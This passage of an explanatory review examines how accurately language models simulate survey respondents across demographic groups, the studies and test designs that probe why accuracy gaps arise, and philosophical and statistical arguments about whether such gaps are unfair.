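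Abeliuk and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate how each trait affected p, Llama-13b's chance of predicting a respondent correctly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Here a depends on the question, and each X is a trait. A coefficient β multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by e^β. The p-values are in brackets (the study's notes call them standard errors, but they fit its significance stars only as p-values):

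| Trait, and comparison group | Chile | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.24 (0.017) | 0.01 (0.960) |
| Low education, compared with high | −0.51 (0.001) | −0.13 (0.870) |
| Low income, compared with high | −0.01 (0.97) | −0.50 (0.032) |
| Senior adults, compared with young adults | −0.38 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.756) |
| Religious, compared with not religious | −0.23 (0.03) | −0.23 (0.128) |
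| Non-white, compared with white | not included | 0.12 (0.514) |
| Left, compared with no political identity | 1.09 (below 0.001) | 1.08 (below 0.001) |
| Right, compared with no political identity | 1.15 (below 0.001) | 0.24 (0.341) |

In Chile, Llama-13b's odds of a correct prediction were 0.60 times as high for people with little education as for otherwise similar highly educated people. If the model had a 65 percent chance of predicting a highly educated person correctly, its chance for a similar person with little education would be 53 percent. If its chance were 65 percent for a man, it would be 59 percent for an otherwise similar woman.

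The gender and education gaps were concentrated in particular combinations of traits. Llama-13b was about as accurate for non-religious women as for non-religious men, so the gender gap came from religious women. The education gap was large on the left but small among people with no political identity. Llama-13b may have assigned standard left-wing views to every left-wing Chilean, including less educated people who did not hold them.

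These coefficients can't separate the explanations, because the regression uses only whether Llama-13b's predictions were right or wrong and doesn't compare them with the random forest's. Less educated Chileans might simply be harder to predict, as less educated Americans were in Kim and Lee's data.

The study's summary of its American results also conflicts with its own figures. The abstract lists race as a significant influence on accuracy in the United States, but the main coefficient for race is small and not significant (p = 0.51). A second regression, which lets the effect of race differ between women and men, gives a negative term for non-white women, but its p-value is 0.08. The term for left-leaning women is positive (1.58, p = 0.003) and, combined with the main effect of gender, implies that Llama-13b predicted them better than left-leaning men, although the discussion describes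 these women as particularly disadvantaged.

The American sample is also small. The researchers removed incomplete records, which left only 660 of more than 8,000 respondents, and people who answer every question may not be typical. All four language models are now several generations old.

In another of the study's experiments, Llama-13b predicted presidential votes 19 points more accurately in the United States than in Chile when given full profiles. The gap fell to 7 points when the researchers removed ideology, party and political interest from the prompt. On abortion, it fell from 12 points to 3. Political labels may reveal more about Americans than about Chileans, or Llama-13b may be better at using the American labels. Training a random forest with and without these labels, and testing it on new people, could show which explanation is right.

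### Equal samples from nine regions

Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, avoided two of these problems by testing their random forests on people who were not in the training data and by using groups of equal size. Their data came from the World Values Survey, and most of their tests used 30 yes-or-no questions. A forest trained on 1 percent of the survey correctly predicted 72 percent of the answers of 384 new people, and one trained on 95 percent predicted 75 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both reached 71 percent.

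The researchers then drew 384 people from each of nine world regions and eight religious groups, and predicted their answers with five smaller open models. Average accuracy was 67.6 percent for Europe but 54.0 percent for the Middle East, and 66.0 percent for Roman Catholics but 55.1 percent for Muslims. Differences in sample size can't explain these gaps, because every group had the same number of people. Opinions in the lower-scoring groups could still be harder to predict, and the forests' figures can't rule this out because they combine all regions.

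The study also includes an intervention test. Sinacola and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, the original and a variant called Dolphin with fewer safety filters:

| | Llama-3-8B | Dolphin variant |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Southeast Asia | 52.0% | 59.4% |
| Gap | 15.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Roman Catholics | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| Buddhists | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| Gap | 12.4 points | 11.0 points |

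The regional gap shrank by a third, while the gap between Catholics and Buddhists barely changed. The survey answers were the same in both tests, so about 5 points of the original regional gap must have come from the model. Filters are only one possible reason, since Dolphin's developers also trained it on additional text. In the comparison that mixed all regions, removing filters did not always help. The Dolphin variant of Mistral-7B reached 53 percent, compared with 63 percent for the original.

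### Training on survey answers

If a model has learned a false picture of a group, training it on that group's real answers should correct the picture. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They trained four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to predict the share of each demographic group that chose each option. The data covered 22 groups, with an equal number of training examples for each. They then tested the models on about 500 other questions from the same panel and 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS).

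Average error fell substantially. On the GSS, the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers was between 0.160 and 0.206 before training, depending on the model, and between 0.096 and 0.121 afterwards. Sampling error keeps even perfect predictions from scoring zero. Suh and colleagues estimated this floor by repeatedly resampling the respondents, and then calculated how much of the avoidable error the training had removed:

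share removed = (error before − error after) / (error before − floor)

For Llama-2-7B on the Pew questions, the share lay between 38 and 54 percent in all 22 groups. The researchers concluded that training had not disproportionately favoured any group. But equal shares don't guarantee that gaps shrink. If training removes the same share f in two groups, then

gap after = (1 − f) × gap before + f × difference between the floors

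Small groups have higher floors, so the gap between them and large groups can grow even when both make the same relative progress.

The group figures for the GSS show how varied the effect on gaps was. In this table, calculated from Suh and colleagues' figures, a positive number means a larger error for the group named first:

| Gap in error, before → after | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
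|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans minus Democrats | −0.014 → 0.020 | 0.037 → 0.025 | 0.007 → 0.024 | 0.059 → 0.017 |
| Less than high school minus college graduates | −0.015 → 0.024 | 0.007 → 0.016 | 0.005 → 0.022 | 0.043 → 0.031 |
| Hispanic minus white | 0.014 → 0.028 | 0.012 → 0.019 | 0.001 → 0.032 | 0.019 → 0.032 |

Llama-3-70B was the most accurate model before training and had by far the largest party gap. Training removed about 70 percent of that gap, which suggests that most of it came from the model misrepresenting the opinions of one or both parties. The floors for Democrats and Republicans are almost identical, so sampling error contributed little to the gap. On the Pew questions, the party gap shrank in all four models. It ranged from 0.020 to 0.077 before training and from 0.006 to 0.014 after.

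In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the GSS party gap was close to zero or favoured Republicans before training, and it favoured Democrats afterwards. These models had been inaccurate for both parties, and training improved their predictions more for Democrats. The party gaps of the four models differed by up to 0.073 before training and by up to 0.008 afterwards. The differences that disappeared must have come from the models. The remaining gap of about 0.02 could mean that Republicans' answers to these questions are harder to predict, or it could be a shared effect of training on the same Pew data.

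The error gap between Hispanic and white respondents on the GSS grew in every model, even though the error fell for both groups. This is partly because the error floor is higher for Hispanic respondents (0.050) than for white respondents (0.014). After a rough correction that subtracts the squared floor from the squared error, the gap for Llama-3-70B still grew from about 0.012 to 0.022.

Training also made the models better at adjusting their predictions to the group in the prompt. Before training, Llama-2-7B's predictions for a given level of education were not reliably closer to that group's real answers than its predictions for other levels were. After training, they were closer, even for levels of education missing from the training data. This conflicts with da Silva and colleagues' finding that training on German or Mexican answers did not help models reproduce group differences. Suh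 and colleagues used one country, many more groups and profiles with a single trait, any of which might explain the conflicting results.

The benefits may not extend to every new question. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained models on Suh and colleagues' data and tested them on two further questions from the Pew panel, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. The predicted averages were off by 45 and 33 percent, compared with 48 and 31 percent for plain demographic prompting, so the training made little difference.

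Krsteski and colleagues also show why a smaller gap is not always an improvement. They trained a model to predict how many calories people had eaten in a day, then used 100 real answers to shift all its predictions by the same amount. The error in the predicted average fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent for men but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. The gap in error between the sexes shrank from 9.2 points to 1.4, partly because the predictions for women got worse.

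### Examples in the prompt

A simpler intervention is to put real survey answers into the prompt. In *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, Simmons and Savinov (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5, which is now mainly of historical interest. The model had to predict how warmly demographic groups in the ANES felt towards 11 social and political groups, such as Muslims or conservatives, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt included up to six examples, each with another demographic group's traits and average ratings.

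The average error fell as Simmons and Savinov added examples, but the gap between racial groups widened. Errors for non-Hispanic white respondents, already the smallest, kept falling, while those for other racial groups hardly changed. Simmons and Savinov suspect that choosing the examples at random widened the gap. About three quarters of the respondents were white, and Black and Hispanic respondents made up about an eighth each. If the examples follow these proportions, six of them include 4.5 white profiles on average but less than one from each minority group. The model would then get many examples similar to a white target group and few similar to a Black or Hispanic one.

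The researchers also told the model how the target group itself had rated some of the 11 groups. As the number of known ratings grew, predictions of the remaining ratings kept improving for white respondents. For Black respondents, the error was roughly constant with up to five known ratings and then rose. An unrepresentative choice of examples can't explain this, because the added ratings came from Black respondents themselves.

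### Interviews with the people themselves

An interview can give a model much more information about a person than a list of traits can. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Participants described their lives and their views on society, then answered questions from the GSS, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers.

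Given only demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 60.4 percent of answers correctly, about the same as always guessing the most common answer (59.3 percent). It reached 69.4 percent with the interviews and 72.8 percent when it also had the person's answers to other survey questions. People repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time.

Park and colleagues measured each subgroup gap as the accuracy for the best-predicted group minus that for the worst, which they call the demographic parity difference:

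| Gap, in percentage points | Demographics only | Interview and other answers | People's own repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The average error fell and these gaps shrank too, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Interviews alone did not clearly reduce the 6.9-point gap by ideology, and they widened the gap by race by 1.8 points. Gender gaps were close to zero throughout.

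The last column is direct evidence that some groups' answers are less stable than others', which Converse could only infer for people with different levels of education. It also suggests roughly how much of each gap a better model could remove. The education gap was almost twice as large as the gap in people's own consistency when predictions used demographics alone, but no larger when they used richer information.

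The measure does not identify the best- and worst-predicted groups, so the matching figures of 5.2 points for ideology could refer to different groups. Chance variation in small groups also inflates the measure. Only 2.3 percent of participants, about 24 people, had not finished high school. If they formed their own category, they could account for much of the education gap.

The richer information may have shrunk the gaps by reducing noise or by replacing stereotypes. The researchers' other models help show which matters more for overall accuracy. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the same questions. With demographic facts alone, it was 62.2 percent accurate, barely better than Claude Opus 5.5, which had no such training. With interviews and survey answers, it was 75.2 percent accurate. If stereotypes had caused most of the errors in demographic prompting,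 training on real answers should have helped more. The main problem seems to be that a few traits reveal little about a person, which supports the survey explanation of overall error but not necessarily of the gaps.

Gradient-boosted trees, given demographics and other survey answers, correctly predicted 72.6 percent of the answers of people outside their training data. Claude Opus 5.5's best result was almost the same, so comparing the two methods' accuracy gaps in each group would be a fair comparator test.

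Claude Opus 5.5 also had almost no political lean. On 92 questions related to ideology, its predictions from demographics were 0.03 standard deviations more liberal than the real answers. The consistent lean that Chapala and colleagues found in older models may be shrinking.

Some of the gains arose because the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten. Three of the researchers also have a financial interest in the subject because they founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour with AI.

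### Personas and life histories

Two-hour interviews are expensive, so other researchers have tried using existing data. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write short personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to unrelated surveys. They then had 30 personas from each demographic group answer a target survey. The personas rarely did better than a prompt that named a single trait, such as "You are Male", partly because the model had to guess each person's traits from the data and often assigned the persona to the wrong group.

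Personas built from the target survey itself worked better. When the researchers built them from 80 percent of the GSS questions and tested them on the rest, the error was 5 to 15 percent lower than with a single trait, depending on how they split the questions. Error fell most for the smallest demographic groups, which narrowed the gap between small and large groups.

This result may be too favourable because the personas came from the same respondents whose remaining answers served as the test. In a group of 60 respondents, 30 personas could represent half the people in the test, so the model could match the peculiarities of this sample without predicting the wider group any better. Building personas from one half of each group and testing them on the other half would show whether this happened.

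Life histories add information about how people change. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Understanding Society, a British survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. Their system, LifeMem, stores the events in a person's life and retrieves those relevant to each question. It also trains a small add-on to the language model for each person and updates it after every round of the survey.

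In tests on 100 people with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, LifeMem's answers were closer to the real distribution than answers based on demographic profiles. Its answers for people in the same group also varied more realistically, which suggests that LifeMem reduces flattening. The study did not compare accuracy between groups, so it does not show whether accuracy became more equal.

As a control, the study gave the model randomly chosen life events. With Llama-3.1-8B, random events alone produced 43 percent of LifeMem's improvement in the distribution of answers. Extra detail can evidently make a silicon sample more realistic even when it contains little information about the person being simulated.

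### Why neither test is decisive alone

If a language model and a comparator show the same accuracy gap between groups, that doesn't prove that the less accurately predicted group's answers are hard to predict, since both methods may have had too little data from its members. A larger gap for the language model is also ambiguous. The comparator learns from recent survey answers, while a prompted language model relies on older text, so the excess may reflect a stereotype or only outdated information about the group. A comparator that is too simple can also miss how traits combine in a small group, which would make its own gap too large and hide the language model's excess.

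The intervention test has a different weakness. Both the model explanation and the survey explanation predict that interviews will shrink the gaps, because more facts about a person reduce noise and also make the model less likely to rely on a stereotype. Most of the gaps did shrink in Park and colleagues' study. Training on survey answers is more informative, because it can correct a stereotype without adding facts about the respondent. But a gap that remains after training may come from unpredictable answers, too few examples, or a flaw in the model that the training did not fix.

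### A design that could decide between them

A stronger study would combine the tests. Researchers would give the language model and the comparator a short demographic profile, then give both of them a long profile that includes answers to other questions. The table shows invented gaps in accuracy between two groups, in percentage points, for each explanation:

| | Short profile, language model | Short profile, comparator | Long profile, language model | Long profile, comparator |
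|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey data cause the gap | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| The model causes the gap | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Arbitrary errors, question 1 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Arbitrary errors, question 2 | −6 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

If the survey data cause the unequal accuracy, the two methods' accuracy gaps shrink together. If a stereotype causes it, the language model's gap is larger than the other method's at first, but the difference disappears as the model is given more information about each person. If arbitrary errors cause it, the language model's gap is much larger on individual questions, but the difference averages out across questions, as it does here.

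Detecting that last pattern requires many questions. If the excess gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the average over four questions has a standard error of 5 points, which could easily hide a consistent excess of 3 points. With 100 questions, the standard error is 1 point.

The comparison model must predict the answers of people it was not trained on, or it will memorize their answers, as the random forest in the Chilean study probably did. Researchers can divide the sample into five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested everyone once. They should also use both a simple regression and at least one flexible method, such as boosted trees.

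Equal group sizes in training keep a method from mainly fitting the majority's patterns, and equal sizes in testing give every group the same sampling error. With 1,000 people per group and an accuracy of about 65 percent, the margin of error for the accuracy gap between two groups on one question is about 4 points. With the 384 people per group that Sinacola and colleagues used, it is nearly 7 points.

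Every participant should answer the questions twice so that the researchers can compare how consistent each group's answers are. They should report consistency for each group, not only the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Testing several language models from different developers would show which errors are specific to one model. Some prompts should include another person's interview to control for the effect of extra detail.

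Park and colleagues' data already contain long profiles, repeated answers and a comparator tested on new people. Their main shortcoming for this purpose is that the sample of 1,052 people includes too few members of most minority groups.

Even the full design would miss survey errors that arise when a group consistently reads a question differently from everyone else. Its members will give the same answers when asked again, and the comparator will learn to predict those answers as if they were real opinions. To find such errors, researchers would need evidence from outside the survey, such as voting records or interviews about what people thought the question meant.

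## Whether unequal accuracy harms people

Suppose a city council buys a silicon sample instead of a survey to find out whether residents support a new bus lane, and the model predicts white residents' answers more accurately than Hispanic residents'. Comparator and intervention tests might reveal the cause of this gap, but people who agree on the cause can still disagree about whether the gap harms anyone.

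### Who could lose out

The council's analyst could draw a false conclusion from the predictions, and Hispanic residents could suffer because simulated answers have replaced their own. Unequal accuracy could also affect people whose AI assistants guess their views, for example to draft a letter to the council or choose which news to show them.

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness use separate terms for the harms that might follow:

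- A quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for some people than for others. An assistant that misjudged its less educated users more often would be an example.
- A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. Simulated non-binary people who all complain about pronouns are an example.
- An allocative harm occurs when a system leads someone to distribute money, jobs or services unfairly. The council would do this kind of harm if it cut a bus route that Hispanic residents wanted because the model predicted that they didn't.

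A wrong prediction that hurts only the analyst who relied on it is an ordinary mistake, but it can also harm other people. A campaign that targets the wrong group mostly wastes its own money, while a council that does so can deprive people of a service. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulated answers would have led a campaign to target the wrong group in at least half the cases.

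Accuracy scores for silicon samples compare predictions with survey answers, so they do not measure these harms. A gap in accuracy on a survey test may not carry over to an assistant, because an assistant can learn much more about its user than age, race and party, and the user can correct it.

### Unequal accuracy as an injustice in itself

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model can be unjust regardless of how people use it. They consider a model unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing its performance for advantaged ones.

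Lazar and Stone start from the claim that many tools, from censuses to medical research, are designed with advantaged people's experience as the norm and therefore work better for them. The poorer performance for everyone else, they argue, helps keep those people disadvantaged. They give the example of exam-monitoring software that works less well for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. They conclude that model builders should prioritize disadvantaged groups, to make up for past injustice and avoid contributing to more.

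The principle does not require equal accuracy. Suppose a model correctly predicts the opinions of 80 percent of white residents and 65 percent of Hispanic residents. If better training data would raise accuracy to 72 percent for Hispanic residents and lower it to 79 percent for white residents, the existing model is probably unjust. If each point gained for Hispanic residents would lower accuracy for white residents by ten points, the model might be just despite the 15-point gap. The principle does not define what counts as disproportionate.

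In Lazar and Stone's view, a gap is a milder injustice if it has an innocent statistical cause, and a worse one if the model was trained on data from an unjust past or is endorsed by a powerful organisation. A model that caricatures Black women would therefore be a more serious case than one that predicts a group poorly because its members often change their answers. So although they object to gaps whatever their cause, Lazar and Stone have a reason to find out where a gap comes from.

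Their principle applies only to systematically disadvantaged groups, so it does not obviously cover the most consistent gap in the research, which is between Democrats and Republicans. Someone who thinks it wrongs Republicans to predict their opinions less accurately needs another argument, such as that both sides of a political contest should be treated alike.

### Predictions and decisions

Others think a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that only a whole decision system can be fair or unfair, because fairness concerns consequences for people's lives. A bank, for instance, bases a loan decision on the predicted chance of repayment, the interest rate and its business strategy. The same prediction can therefore lead to different decisions, some fair and some unfair.

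On this view, a silicon sample that predicts Hispanic residents' opinions poorly does them no harm if the council never looks at it. It could even help them if the council responded to the errors by interviewing more Hispanic residents in person.

Scantamburlo and colleagues still hold developers responsible for supplying a robust prediction and all the information a decision-maker needs to treat people fairly. For a silicon sample, that information would surely include its accuracy for each group, so in practice their view requires much of what Lazar and Stone want.

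Lazar and Stone reply that judging predictions only by the resulting decisions is circular, because people often justify a decision by citing the prediction behind it. They also worry that developers who judge a model only by its outcomes might adjust its predictions to bring about the society they prefer, bypassing the democratic process. They relate unjust predictions to what philosophers call doxastic wrongs, which means wronging someone simply by what one believes about them. This last argument is harder to apply to a silicon sample, because it is unclear who holds the belief when a model produces a number that nobody reads.

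The distinction between predicting and acting also matters less for assistants. Scantamburlo and colleagues consider decisions that one party makes about another, such as loans, and note that their findings do not directly apply when people receive predictions and decide for themselves. If an assistant shows a draft letter to its user, the user can correct a wrong guess. But if it silently leaves out news stories that it predicts the user will dislike, the guess takes effect at once and the user may never notice.

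Another defence of unequal accuracy is that some groups' answers are harder to predict, and it seems odd to blame a model for that. Lazar and Stone accept this defence for an idealised case by the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which an innocent statistical effect fully explains the gap, the groups face no background injustice and nothing is at stake. They think the case starts to look unfair once the predictions repeatedly bring benefits and burdens, and more so once one group is already disadvantaged.

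According to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), unequal predictive performance could count as discrimination where EU discrimination law applies to a model. The fact that some groups are harder to predict may therefore not be a legal excuse. The remedy depends partly on the cause of the gap. For example, if a model is too simple to fit a minority whose data differ from the majority's, giving that minority more weight in training can help.

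### Why a model cannot be fair by every measure

The defence based on predictability has mathematical support. When two groups hold an opinion at different rates, a model that meets one reasonable standard of equal treatment must usually violate another.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 people a probability of favouring a policy, either 0.8 or 0.2. Group A contains 50 people with each score, while group B contains 20 with the high score and 80 with the low one. The model is calibrated in both groups, which means that in each group, 80 percent of the people given 0.8 favour the policy and 20 percent of those given 0.2 do. An analyst labels everyone with the high score a supporter.

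| | Group A (100) | Group B (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Really favour | 50 | 32 |
| Labelled as supporters | 50 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision, "favour" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall, "favour" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Opponents labelled as supporters | 20% | 6% |
| Average probability for real supporters | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average probability for real opponents | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, and its probabilities mean the same thing in each. Yet it misses half of the supporters in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. This happens because most people in group B have the low score, so a larger share of that group's supporters have it too.

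*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. The proof concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for real supporters in both groups, and the same average score for real opponents in both groups. All three can hold together only if both groups have the same share of supporters or the model predicts perfectly.

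A short calculation shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of its supporters and s₀ that of its opponents. In a calibrated model, the average score of the whole group equals the base rate:

b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀ = b

Rearranging gives

b / (1 − b) = s₀ / (1 − s₁)

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect model, for which s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, so the right-hand side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result also applies to a human pollster who guesses people's opinions.

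Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no labels. The share of opponents whom a model mislabels as supporters is

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't have both the same recall and the same false positive rate. Chouldechova used this to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its defenders replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce some imbalance in the error rates.

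These results show that a model can't meet all the standards at once, but it may still do worse than it could on every one of them, so they don't justify every gap. They also don't determine which standard matters most. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

For opinion surveys, the choice depends on what the predictions are for. A pollster who averages the probabilities in the example gets 50 percent support in group A and 32 percent in group B, both correct, so this pollster needs calibration. A charity that writes only to predicted supporters would miss 16 of the 32 people in group B who might have welcomed its letter, and for them equal recall would matter more. The model's errors are harmless in the poll but affect the groups unequally in the mailing, which is a strong reason to judge a gap in accuracy by how the predictions are used.

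### Which uses and errors are worse

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, examined one such use in fact-checking. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check first partly by how harmful different groups would find them if they were false. The researchers had seven model versions rate the potential harm of 160 claims as a man or as a woman would, and compared the ratings with those of volunteers recruited online.

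Three versions of GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate the differences between women and men, while GPT-4, Llama 3 and two other models understated real ones. The GPT-3.5 versions even rated obvious truths such as "A circle is round" differently for women and men. Women were more concerned than men about claims on abortion, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 both understated that difference by 0.89 points on the rating scale. Exaggerating differences could make fact-checkers waste effort on disagreements that don't exist, and it reinforces stereotypes. Understating them could lead fact-checkers to neglect claims that matter mainly to women.

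Neumann and colleagues suggest that predicting a nonexistent division on an uncontroversial subject is probably worse than exaggerating one on a subject known to divide people. They also propose a check that needs no human answers. A model's prediction for the average person should lie between its predictions for women and for men, since nearly everyone belongs to one of the two groups. Only 20 percent of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed, and in the rest at least one of the three predictions had to be wrong.

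Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, add a distinction between punitive and supportive uses. They compare two systems that send police patrols to the same neighbourhoods. One forecasts crime from historical records, and the other uses footage from cameras spread evenly across the city to respond to reported crimes. Both expose residents of minority neighbourhoods to more mistaken stops. Loi and colleagues argue that Lazar and Stone's principle can't explain why the forecasts seem less fair, because both systems operate in the same unjust society.

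They propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who committed a crime, but past crime locations would often be a poor guide, because segregation and disinvestment helped concentrate crime in certain places. Using evidence that fails this test to punish or restrict people calls for more caution.

Opinion predictions could fail the same test. If a racial group distrusts the police because officers have treated it badly, race helps a model predict that distrust only because of the mistreatment. A city could help the group by using the prediction to improve its complaints service, but if it used the prediction to mark residents as uncooperative, it would be punishing them for the effects of earlier mistreatment. This objection would apply even if the predictions were perfectly accurate for every group.

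### Simulated votes in three presidential elections

A model that is equally accurate for two groups can still misrepresent them if its errors within each group mostly go in the same direction.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured such one-sided errors. They used the ANES for 2012, 2016 and 2020, and included everyone who reported a vote for one of the two main presidential candidates and had a complete profile. This gave them 3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 voters. Each profile listed race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each vote five times, and the majority prediction counted. For each group, the researchers calculated

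error = predicted Democratic share − reported Democratic share

Both models predicted about 85 percent of individual 2020 votes correctly and came within about 3 points of the overall Democratic share, but their errors varied much more by race. Both models' estimates were almost 14 points too Democratic for Native American voters but within 1 point for Black voters. Claude's estimate for white voters was 4 points too Republican, and Llama's estimate for Asian and Pacific Islander voters was 8 points too Democratic.

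The largest of these errors, for Native American voters, is also the least certain, because the sample included only 89 of them. If a model predicted 80 percent of their votes correctly, the margin of error would be about 9 points. The errors by race also varied between elections, and in 2016 Claude had no statistically clear error for any racial group.

The errors by gender and education were more consistent:

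| Error in Democratic share, in points | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Claude | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Men, Llama | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| Women, Claude | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school or less, Claude | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| High school or less, Llama | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

Both models overestimated the Republican vote among men and less educated voters in every election. Claude's predicted gap between women and men was about three times the real one. Repeating the question did not help, because Claude predicted the same vote all five times for more than 99 percent of people.

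To find the source of the errors, Qi and colleagues gave the models a single trait and no other information. Claude then assigned everyone in a group to the same candidate in all 20 repetitions, which made the gender gap 18 times too wide. Next, the researchers gave the models the full profile with one trait missing. The table shows the size of the errors for 2020, regardless of direction:

| Trait left out | Claude, largest group error | Claude, average group error | Llama, largest group error | Llama, average group error |
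|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

Individual accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points in any of these tests. Leaving out gender made both models more accurate about women and men as groups. Leaving out education helped Claude but made no clear difference to Llama. The study's abstract mentions only the 64 percent reduction for Claude, without naming the model.

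Leaving out race did harm, because Claude then made Black voters look 18.5 points too Republican, compared with an error of under 1 point with the full profile. A developer who removed race hoping to avoid discrimination would have misrepresented the group Claude predicted most accurately with the full profile.

Telling the model to be fair could also make its predictions less accurate for some groups. Qi and colleagues added an instruction that warned the model against consistently understating the voting preferences of people of the voter's race or ethnicity. Claude's error rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points for Native American voters in 2020, and from 4 to 14 points for Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 2012. The instruction implies that people of the same race share a political preference, so it may have encouraged the stereotyping it was meant to correct.

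A longer prompt, which separated the voter's individual traits from the community's preferences, reduced Llama's largest errors by gender and education in 2012 and 2016. It made the predictions for every group more Democratic rather than correcting particular groups. The researchers also changed Llama's internal activity directly, using a pattern that distinguished white from non-white voters. This moved 315 predicted votes to the Democrat and 52 to the Republican, and raised the error in the overall vote share from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

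The best correction in the study is therefore to choose carefully which traits to include. But Qi and colleagues tested this only on votes between two candidates. Leaving out gender could hide a real difference on an issue that divides women and men more sharply. To find out which traits to drop, an analyst has to compare predictions with real answers from the groups in question.

### The risk of accurate predictions

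Greater accuracy can also harm people. In the first version of their paper, Kim and Lee warned that a model like theirs can estimate opinions that people chose not to share. An employer might use it to screen job applicants by views they never agreed to disclose. Kim and Lee also saw a threat to personal autonomy when a model fills in an answer for someone who refused to give one or was unsure.

Kim and Lee described profiling as a risk to individuals, but some groups would be more exposed to it than others. Their model was most accurate for white respondents, people with more education and income, and strong partisans, so these people would be the easiest to profile. Kim and Lee also feared that if decision-makers rely on the model, it could marginalise the "less predictable voices of minority groups". Closing the gap by improving predictions for minorities would reduce this danger but make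 them easier to profile.

Low accuracy gives people little protection, however. An employer who trusts a poor model will still reject applicants, some for opinions they don't hold. Rules against using predicted opinions in hiring would protect everyone, whether or not the predictions were accurate. A council that only needs to know how many residents support a bus lane has no reason to keep a prediction about any named person.

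### Correcting predictions with real answers

For estimates of a group's average opinion, researchers can correct a model's errors without knowing what caused them. Wei and Zhu do this by combining predictions for a very large population file with real answers from a smaller survey:

corrected estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

Suppose the model predicts that 62 percent of all residents support the bus lane. Among survey respondents, it predicts 63 percent on average, but only 51 percent support the lane. The model overestimates respondents' support by 12 points, so the corrected estimate for all residents is 62 − 12 = 50 percent. This correction works the same way whether the error came from a stereotype, old training text or an arbitrary bias on this question, because the survey measures the error directly.

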